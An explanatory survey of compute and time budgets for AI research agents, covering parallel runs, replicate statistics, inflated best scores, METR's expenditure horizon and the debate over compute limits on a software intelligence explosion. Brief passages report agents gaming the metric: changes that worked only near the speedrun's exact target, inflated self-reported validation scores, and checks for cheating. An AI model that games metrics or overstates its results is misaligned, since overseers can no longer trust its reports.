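*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. A coding agent worked on data-science competitions for 24 hours in one continuous session. Its instructions stated the time limit, and it could check how much time remained. It chose what to try next without a search rule.

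The agent began with a mixture of work on data, features, model design and training, then spent more and more of its effort on combining models and adjusting their outputs as the session went on. An agent planning well for a fixed deadline would make this shift, but there may be a simpler explanation, since an agent has to build several models before it can combine them. Giving the same agent different time limits would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that plans for the deadline should shift sooner when it has less time.

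The agent also won medals significantly more often than versions that followed one of four fixed search strategies. This suggests that a strong agent may not need a rule for choosing what to improve. But none of the four strategies took running time into account, so the comparison doesn't show whether a rule like the one in MARS would help.

The best score rose quickly, levelled off after 5 to 10 hours, and then improved only in occasional jumps. The researchers estimate that a day on the GPU costs $24 to $85, so the last 14 hours cost $14 to $50 per competition. An agent that weighed gain per hour might have stopped or moved to another problem. These agents had no reason to do so, because they gained nothing by leaving time unused and the harness prompted them to continue whenever they paused.

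MARS also gained less from later hours. With the same language model, it won a medal in 28.4% of competitions when it had 4 hours and in 43.1% when it had 24, or about 1.5 times as many medals in six times as much time.

To choose by gain per hour, an agent also has to know how long an experiment will take, and the agents in ComputeWise often misjudged this badly. *Beyond a Better Score* (Ma, Venetoulias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SIDERIUS that runs each proposed model briefly on the GPU that will train it, uses the measurements to estimate the time and memory for the full run, and checks that the experiment fits the budget. It monitors the full run for overruns, then uses the measured time and memory when it plans the next experiment.

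The researchers tested SIDERIUS on recovering weak signals from a dark-matter detector's noisy recordings, using one H100 for 24 hours. In its best configuration, 63.8% of the models it proposed finished and passed checks for degenerate outputs and cheating, compared with 1.6% when the same language model worked in Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool. SIDERIUS also had specialised tools for designing and checking models, so the cost estimates can explain only part of this difference.

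## What can parallel runs make up for?

An agent that is short of time but has spare GPUs can make several attempts at once. Suppose a ten-hour run on eight GPUs succeeds half the time and attempts are independent. If the agent runs four attempts in parallel, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and it has its answer in ten hours. Making up to four attempts one after another gives the same chance of success. On average, this takes longer but uses fewer GPU-hours, because the agent can stop at the first success.

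| Attempts at once | Longest time | Average time | Average GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 19 hours | 150 |
| 2 | 20 hours | 12.5 hours | 200 |
| 4 | 10 hours | 10 hours | 320 |

Running all four at once always costs four runs. One at a time, the agent needs just under two runs on average.

Parallel attempts are better when wall-clock time is short. In 24 hours, an agent can make only two attempts in sequence, but four if it runs them in pairs. Parallel attempts don't help when GPU-hours are short. A budget of 160 GPU-hours is enough for two attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% whether they run in parallel or in sequence. But running them in sequence saves half the budget whenever the first one succeeds.

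An agent that runs its attempts in sequence can also learn from each failure. If reading the first failed run raises the success rate of later attempts from 50% to 70%, the agent succeeds within three attempts 95.5% of the time. That is slightly better than four parallel attempts, and it uses 132 GPU-hours on average instead of 320.

Extra GPUs do not speed up the agent's own work. In short experiments on nanochat, *AutoScientists* cut the wall-clock time per experiment by a factor of only 1.52 with two GPUs and 2.18 with four, because the language model took just as long to reason about each experiment. That reasoning time matters less when a run takes hours.

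### What if the attempts share a mistake?

If an agent copies one faulty data loader into four parallel runs, all four fail. Suppose that a shared fault spoils every attempt in a fifth of projects, and that each attempt otherwise succeeds 62.5% of the time. A single attempt then succeeds half the time, but the chance that at least one of four parallel attempts succeeds is 78%, instead of the 94% it would be if failures were independent. More attempts can't raise that chance above 80%. An agent working in sequence could find the fault after the first failure and fix it. An agent short of time could start one run a few minutes early and check it for faults before starting the others.

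Parallel agents can all have the same idea, just as they can all have the same bug. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the data, code and baselines from five conference papers but withheld each paper's proposed method, so the agents had to invent their own. One task was to teach a model new classes without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined small trainable add-ons with a penalty for changing important weights, though the methods had different names. If that approach is wrong for the task, running 20 agents in parallel is little better than running one.

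Runs of the same agent can still reach very different scores. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran one agent eight times on the same programming task, and its best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. Each run settled on one family of solutions early and then mostly refined it. Parallel runs help most when results vary this much, which tends to happen on tasks of medium difficulty. In the simple model, a second attempt adds p(1 − p) to the chance of success, which is largest when p is 0.5. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave logic problems of many sizes to three small models. Scores varied most when a model's performance was about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver.

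### Sharing results between runs

Parallel runs can build on each other's results. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 30 data-science competitions from MLE-bench. In the normal version, whenever a GPU became free, the agent picked one or two of the best programs so far and tried to improve or combine them. In a second version, eight GPUs worked separately and every program started from scratch. The table shows the average percentage of human entries that the agent beat.

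| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, building on earlier programs | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, starting from scratch each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 4 GPUs, building on earlier programs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs, building on earlier programs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight GPUs without sharing reached a good score sooner than one GPU but ended at about the same level. With sharing, they ended more than 12 points higher. Four GPUs did as well as eight from 24 hours on, so the extra four only added speed early in the run.

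Sharing may also make better use of each GPU-hour. The eight-GPU version led the one-GPU version by 3.1 points after 24 GPU-hours (three hours on eight GPUs or a day on one) and by 7.5 points after 144. Each average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the early lead could be due to chance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a search on one GPU gets stuck more easily because it has fewer different programs to build on.

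Cai and colleagues alternated between parallel and sequential work. Their method starts four agents and continues with the best one. After a third of the budget has been used, and again after two-thirds, it copies that agent's files to four agents with empty chat histories and continues with the best of them. On 13 tasks, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, this averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs with a quarter of the budget each. On 11 of the tasks, copying the files without clearing the chat history raised the average from 0.45 to 0.57, clearing without copying raised it to 0.55, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

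One long run did best on a code-breaking task, where progress may have depended on building up a single line of work. The budget counted only tokens, so the comparison does not show which method uses the fewest GPU-hours.

### Can agents manage several jobs at once?

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5 a tool for starting several training jobs and checking on them later. The agent's results, measured as a fraction of the result in the original paper, got worse.

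| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.394 | 0.132 |
| Subtasks completed | 26.5% | 11.2% |

With the tool, the agent got a usable score on the main part of only one task, and that score was better than its average without the tool. The agent appears to have had one run per task with the tool, compared with three without it, and scores varied widely between runs, so part of the drop may be chance. All jobs shared a single GPU, so the tool could reduce waiting but not add computing power.

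The records show two ways the coordination failed. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent started three jobs, saw that their logs were empty, and concluded that they had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes, and its final score was zero. On an image-search task, the agent saw an error, kept checking the job for another 22 messages without investigating the cause, and then saw the same error again.

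Agents can also lose time waiting for a job that has stopped. In a run with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a training log stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed its timestamp had not changed, but assumed the program had not yet written its latest output. Training had crashed, and the agent lost more than eight hours. The crash would have been clear if the harness had reported the number of completed steps, and an agent running eight jobs needs such reports even more than an agent running one.

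### Meta's ranking campaign

At Meta, ordinary software handled most of this coordination. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a campaign to improve the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap an empty search bar. The search system handles more than a billion requests a day, and each experiment trained the model on 64 GPUs. The harness used two separate signals to confirm that each job had ended, and it restarted jobs that failed because of temporary faults.

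The first version of the system tested one change at a time. The agent once failed eight times in a row to improve the optimizer's settings before an engineer told it to work on the model's design instead. Early runs took six to ten hours each, so eight of them would take two to three days.

In each round of the second version, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ideas, chose seven changes and wrote the code for all seven in parallel. The system then trained the seven candidates alongside a noise control, which Li and colleagues call a variance probe. It accepted a candidate if its loss was at least 0.0005 lower than the control's.

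| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates at a time | 1 | 7, plus a noise control |
| Time per run | 6–10 hours (early runs) | 3.54 hours (median) |
| Candidate runs | 64 | 1,097 |
| Accepted | 10 (15.6%) | 325 (29.6%) |
| Malformed code edits | 33.8% | 0.8% |

The second campaign lasted 31 days and used about 360,000 GPU-hours, more than 100 times as many as the Athanor campaign. At the rental price Zhou and colleagues used, those hours would cost about $1.26 million. The 1,097 candidates and 155 noise controls averaged 4.02 hours, so running them one after another would have taken about 210 days.

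The agent chose new candidates only 131 times, once per round. A sequential agent with the same average run length could have tested up to 185 candidates in 31 days and learned from each before choosing the next. The parallel system tested about six times as many candidates.

Over the campaign, the model's loss on held-out data fell by 3.4%. Meta then compared the new model with the existing one on live traffic for more than a week. Search volume rose by 0.23% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%). The suggestions also took longer to appear, a delay that the agent's objective did not include. The agent had found its best model well before the campaign ended, so many of the later GPU-hours produced no gain.

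The table is not a controlled comparison of sequential and parallel work. Between the two versions, Li and colleagues also changed the measure of success, gave the agent a list of ideas that had failed, and sped up training. Any of these could have raised the acceptance rate.

The acceptance threshold also let through many changes that did well only by chance. Li and colleagues set it at 0.0005 because that was the average difference between past noise controls. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a change with no effect would beat the control by at least that much about 21% of the time. In a round of seven such changes, at least one would pass more than half the time. An unknown share of the 325 acceptances must therefore be due to chance, and some of the accepted changes made the loss worse. Li and colleagues treat the acceptances as search decisions rather than findings. The test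 on live traffic is better evidence, but it covers only the final combination of changes.

### How many replicates does a comparison need?

An agent can test whether a candidate is really better than the baseline by running replicates of both and comparing the averages. The number of replicates it needs depends on σ, the standard deviation across runs of the same recipe, and Δ, the smallest difference worth detecting.

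With n runs of each recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Suppose the agent tests at the usual 5% level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. Then Δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the power. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / (Δ/σ)² ≈ 16 / (Δ/σ)².

The table applies this to ten-hour runs, where one machine can do one run at a time.

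| Difference to detect | Runs of each recipe | Total runs | Time on one machine | Time on eight machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 8 | 3.3 days | 10 hours |
| 1σ | 16 | 32 | 13 days | 40 hours |
| 0.5σ | 64 | 128 | 53 days | 6.7 days |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. For very small samples, the formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because the agent also has to estimate σ, which may take one or two more runs of each recipe.

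Replicates suit parallel hardware because no run depends on the result of another. Running them all at once uses no more compute than running them in sequence, unless the agent would have stopped early.

An agent can sometimes use fewer runs by pairing them, for example by giving both recipes the same seed and example order. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives the number of pairs as 8/(Δ/s)², where s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. For a difference of 1σ, the formula gives the same 16 runs of each recipe if the two scores in a pair are uncorrelated, and eight of each if their correlation is 0.5.

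Small samples have misled researchers for years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, a standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a similar example in which two algorithms that perform equally well appeared to differ after five runs each (p = 0.031).

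A single run is even riskier. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports tests of language models that train on their own answers. Training on the answers that most of a model's attempts agreed on raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. An agent that ran only the first seed would have adopted a method that lowered accuracy in two of the three runs. Another method gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points with all three seeds.

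### Why is the best score too high?

Testing many candidates in parallel makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose every recipe has a true score of 70 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of four recipes will score about 71.03 on average, and the best of 16 about 71.77. An agent that keeps the highest score would report progress even though no recipe was better than any other.

Usually some recipes really are better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores of K candidates have a standard deviation of s and the independent noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of e, then on average

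measured lead over the group's mean = κ√(s² + e²),

real share of that lead = s²/(s² + e²),

where κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. With 16 candidates, s = 0.5 points and e = 1 point, the winner appears to lead by 2.0 points, but its real lead is only 0.4. More candidates increase κ, so the overstatement grows along with the real gain.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the system scored four new versions on a fixed set of test questions and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the models on 600 questions that the system never used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. The noise in this study came from the choice of questions, whereas training experiments also vary with the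 seed.

A lucky score can also block later improvements. If the agent records 71 for a recipe whose true score is 70, it may reject a later recipe with a true score of 70.8. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing candidates with a new noise control in every round, which took about one run in eight.

Running enough replicates of every candidate would usually take too much compute. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a procedure that needs fewer runs. The system measures the noise between seeds, runs the search, and then repeats only the few best configurations with new seeds. It counts an improvement only if the new scores exceed the noise by a set margin. For 16 ideas, running each once and then repeating the best three five times each takes 31 runs, whereas running 16 replicates of every idea would take 256.

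Finalists can score much lower when they are retested with new seeds. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared two ways of searching for reward formulas for training agents, and retested three finalists from each search with ten new seeds per task instead of three. All three finalists from an evolutionary search dropped by 0.10 to 0.18, from scores of around 0.6, as would be expected if they had been selected by luck. But all three finalists from a random search rose by 0.02 to 0.11, so luck in the selection cannot be the whole explanation. The new seeds may also have been easier or harder than the old ones.

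Fresh test data can correct a reported gain in the same way. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, which increased the number of evaluations by a tenth. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. They also tried stricter rules for accepting changes, but none gave better final results than keeping the highest-scoring version.

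In AIRA2, scoring every program on the same hidden data also improved the search itself. With this scoring, the agents beat 71.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, they beat 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days on eight GPUs did not improve the result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to lucky data splits and faulty evaluation code, which led the search to build on programs that only seemed good.

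## What do results on cheap experiments say about expensive research?

Most tests of research agents use experiments that finish within minutes or hours, because longer ones would make the tests too expensive. Some research that AI companies want to automate costs far more to check. METR's researchers point out that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn how well a new pretraining method works on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). An agent that does well on a benchmark by making hundreds of attempts may get only one or two when the research is expensive.

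In Karpathy's campaign, the agent found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments, or one in 35. Suppose an agent had the same success rate with longer runs, and had one week to make independent attempts one after another.

| Length of run | Attempts in a week | Expected improvements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,016 | 58 | over 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 168 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 1 day | 7 | 0.2 | 18% |
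| 1 week | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. To have a 99% chance of at least one success in seven one-day runs, it would need about half of its changes to work.

In practice, an agent with only seven runs could think longer about each one and try its ideas on small models first, which should raise its success rate. A benchmark with five-minute runs doesn't measure how much, because an agent gains little from being selective when runs are that short.

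Small experiments can produce ideas that work at scale. The optimizer Muon began in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and developers have since adopted it widely. But we can't infer from one success how many other speedrun ideas fail on larger models.

### METR's expenditure horizon

An agent that makes many cheap attempts may still spend more than a person who makes a few well-chosen ones. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of research engineering, plotted the scores of agents and people against the time and money they used. Agents scored higher than people on small budgets but lower on large ones. The spending figures did not include the cost of compute for experiments.

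In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that counts experiments as well as tokens and human labour. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. With less money the agent is the better choice, and with more money the person is. If people need h dollars for each 1% improvement, and the agent achieves an improvement of g(E) percent after spending E dollars, the horizon is the value of E at which

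g(E) = E/h.

The curves cross only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's. An agent that outperformed people at every budget would have no horizon. If agents did so throughout frontier research, AI research would count as automated under many companies' definitions.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants change a training program so that it reaches a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

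To estimate h, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind each record. Corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate, the result for recent records was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

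METR left GPU costs out of the human figure because they were small. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or roughly $240 to $320 per record. Labour came to about $3,550 for each of the six records they discussed. One of them told METR that progress was limited by ideas rather than compute.

The agents divided their spending very differently. METR tested six models, starting each from the March 2026 record, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 in tokens and GPU time over five days, and the agent had continuous access to 32 H100s. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its harness was partly responsible, because agents with constant access to GPUs ran many experiments they probably didn't need.

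Some of the apparent progress was noise. METR had told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs. It then reran every solution reported as an improvement, at least 40 times each, and the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, giving both models a horizon of $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

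METR could check so thoroughly because each run was short. An 85.56-second run on eight GPUs costs about 66 cents at the rental price Zhou and colleagues used, so 40 repeats cost about $27, not counting start-up. Forty repeats of a ten-hour run on eight GPUs would cost about $11,000. In expensive research, a false gain like GPT-5's could easily go undetected because ruling it out would cost too much.

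The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster data loader, which GPT-5.5 wrote after analysing the step times in its training logs. Some rejected changes, such as freezing part of the model once the loss came within 0.001 of the contest's target, worked only near that exact target. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models. The 1% to 1.5% therefore probably overstates how much the agents found that would help a larger training run.

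The horizons also depend heavily on the estimate of human effort, which METR calls highly uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

### Would cheaper experiments have helped?

METR expects that a more economical harness would reach the same gains for less money but would not raise the horizon or the largest gain by much. By definition, if an agent's improvement levels off at G percent before the curves cross, the horizon is h × G, no matter how little the agent spent to get there. If Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.5% improvement immediately and at no cost, then found nothing more, its horizon would have been $3,750 instead of $3,300.

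METR compares this kind of research to picking apples. If an agent can reach only some of the apples, it may pick those more cheaply than a person, but few are left within reach for a second run. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

So on this task, the agents lacked good ideas more than they lacked attempts, which agrees with the contributor's remark. But both pieces of evidence come from a contest in which a try costs less than a dollar, so we can't tell from them whether ideas would still be the main limit if each try cost $10,000. Retries also still had some value in the speedrun, since the newer models kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars.

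The results may already be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called them underwhelming, but added that the metric has blind spots and that the newest models could change that assessment. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

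METR also suggests measuring the horizon in calendar time, or in the number of times an agent may evaluate a solution. A horizon measured in evaluations would be a better guide to expensive research, even if each evaluation took only two minutes, because an agent allowed only ten would have to choose its experiments carefully.

### The argument that compute is the bottleneck

The same question arises for a whole company. If AI agents gave it almost unlimited research labour but no more GPUs, how much faster could it improve its models? The answer helps determine whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, lays out the case that compute would limit progress and then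 argues against it.

Sceptics point out that researchers usually can't tell which machine learning ideas will succeed without running experiments, which need GPUs. Extra agents can use the GPUs more carefully and better coding can help, but progress is still limited by how many experiments the GPUs can run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments. Once the agents have made the experiments as efficient as possible, progress slows unless the company adds compute.

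Economists have a formula for this kind of limit, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour. The weight α sets the importance of compute relative to labour, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α), and more labour can always speed up progress. If ρ is negative, a fixed amount of either input caps the pace of progress, however much of the other is added.

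Let today's values of K, L and Y all be 1, and let α be 0.5. If compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero. What remains is

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

With ρ = −0.4, progress could be at most about 5.7 times as fast as today, no matter how many agents the company had or how clever they were.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
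|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

The research group Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of about −0.4 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch argued that with that value, a software-driven acceleration would die out before efficiency improved tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

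Early evidence would not settle the value of ρ. With ten times the labour, progress is 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0, and a company would struggle to measure its pace of progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Yet the speedup from adding more labour has a low ceiling if ρ is −0.4 and no ceiling if ρ is 0.

### Forethought's replies

Forethought expects that abundant labour would get much more out of each GPU, because agents could design better experiments and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. In the formula, this works like an increase in K, which raises the ceiling in proportion. In ComputeWise's task with nine optimizers, a careful schedule needed 4.0 hours and Claude Opus 5.5 took 19.0. If a whole company could get nearly five times as many answers from its GPUs, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would rise from 5.7 to about 27. However, a good engineer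 could follow that schedule, so a company whose staff already work that way would gain much less.

Choosing good experiments may depend on having run many. One commenter on the essay argued that researchers develop judgement by seeing experimental results, and that this judgement goes out of date as the field moves on. Forethought replied that AI systems could learn from all their copies' work. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might see ten of them and an AI system all 1,000. Sharing results this way would help agents learn more from each one, but the field would still need to run all 1,000 experiments.

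Agents could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. This helps most with changes whose effects are predictable across sizes. The scaling laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted were reliable only near the sizes they had tested, but Forethought's argument depends on extrapolation still working as test runs shrink relative to the final one.

More efficient training code has a similar effect. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same GPUs. Forethought considers this a serious problem for the sceptics, because their argument depends on one essential input staying fixed.

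A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Suppose such an experiment uses 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. The number the company can afford is then

N = 100 × C_total/C_frontier,

where C_total is all its compute and C_frontier is the compute for one frontier run. A company with 20 times the compute of its largest run could afford 2,000 of these experiments if it did nothing else. If its largest run grew to half of its total compute, it could afford only 200. More efficient algorithms don't increase this number if the company keeps its largest run the same size in GPU-hours and uses the savings to make the model better.

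Forethought replied that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. Another commenter questioned whether the number had fallen within each company. A developer that moved from $1 million models to $100 million models could still have spent half of its training compute on 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size. Forethought answered that it thought training runs had outgrown the companies' compute, but it wasn't confident. Figures on how companies have divided their compute over the years could show who is right, but not how useful the experiments were.

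Much of the essay is about why estimates from manufacturing may not apply. In those studies the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make better use of their workers, and estimates of ρ move closer to 0. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times, slightly above the ceiling at ρ = −0.4, though none of them had seen such a situation.

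The history of the field gives another reason to doubt a strongly negative ρ, which would make compute and labour poor substitutes. One commenter estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, and researchers' labour by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra compute is almost worthless, yet companies keep buying more. Another commenter objected that compute had also become much cheaper relative to wages, so the change in quantities has to be compared with the change in prices. Forethought accepted the historical argument against the simple model but thought it weaker against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed much less than total compute.

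If each experiment depends on the result of the last and can't be made shorter, the number of rounds per week also limits progress, even when GPUs are plentiful. Meta's ranking campaign faced a similar limit because its agent tested 1,097 candidates but could learn from their results only 131 times. Forethought doubts that this would prevent a large acceleration but expects it to matter somewhat. More efficient code helps here only if the company uses it to finish each experiment sooner rather than to run more at once.

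Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it finds the low ceilings implausible given everything unlimited labour could do to improve experiments. A sceptic could accept the low ceiling. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) by at least 100,000 within a year. In this view, compute limits would probably not stop the process early but might well stop it later.

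### What have AI companies observed?

In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development. Agents were automating some components, but people remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind credited the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

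This is what we would expect if experiments take up most of a project's time. In Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project, an agent that worked instantly would have saved only about a week. But human review could also explain the result, as could ideas becoming harder to find as fast as the agents improve, so we can't infer the value of ρ from the report. It is still good evidence that automating much of the coding had not, by October, made the whole process much faster at one large company.

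The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

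Both statements can be true. AI may contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if the work is also getting harder. The pace may also have changed since the report. Faster releases are weak evidence of faster research, because a company can release models more often with smaller improvements between them. Kavukcuoglu's remark also doesn't include an estimate of how fast the laboratory would have progressed without AI help.

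Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* says that agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. If so, Google DeepMind could compare how much progress agents and people make with the same number of GPU-hours. That comparison would be far more informative about expensive research than a benchmark.

Outsiders may not see such comparisons. METR had access to internal information at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

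Public records also show no clear acceleration in how fast algorithms improve. METR's researchers collected the history of seven optimization problems, including a contest to train image classifiers, the NanoGPT speedrun, and the chess program Stockfish. Language models contributed to recent records in two of them. None of the seven showed a change as clear as the recent acceleration in mathematics or in finding software vulnerabilities.

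The time and compute that experiments take can't be the whole explanation for the difference. An agent can work on a proof without training a model, but a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, and progress there hasn't clearly accelerated either.
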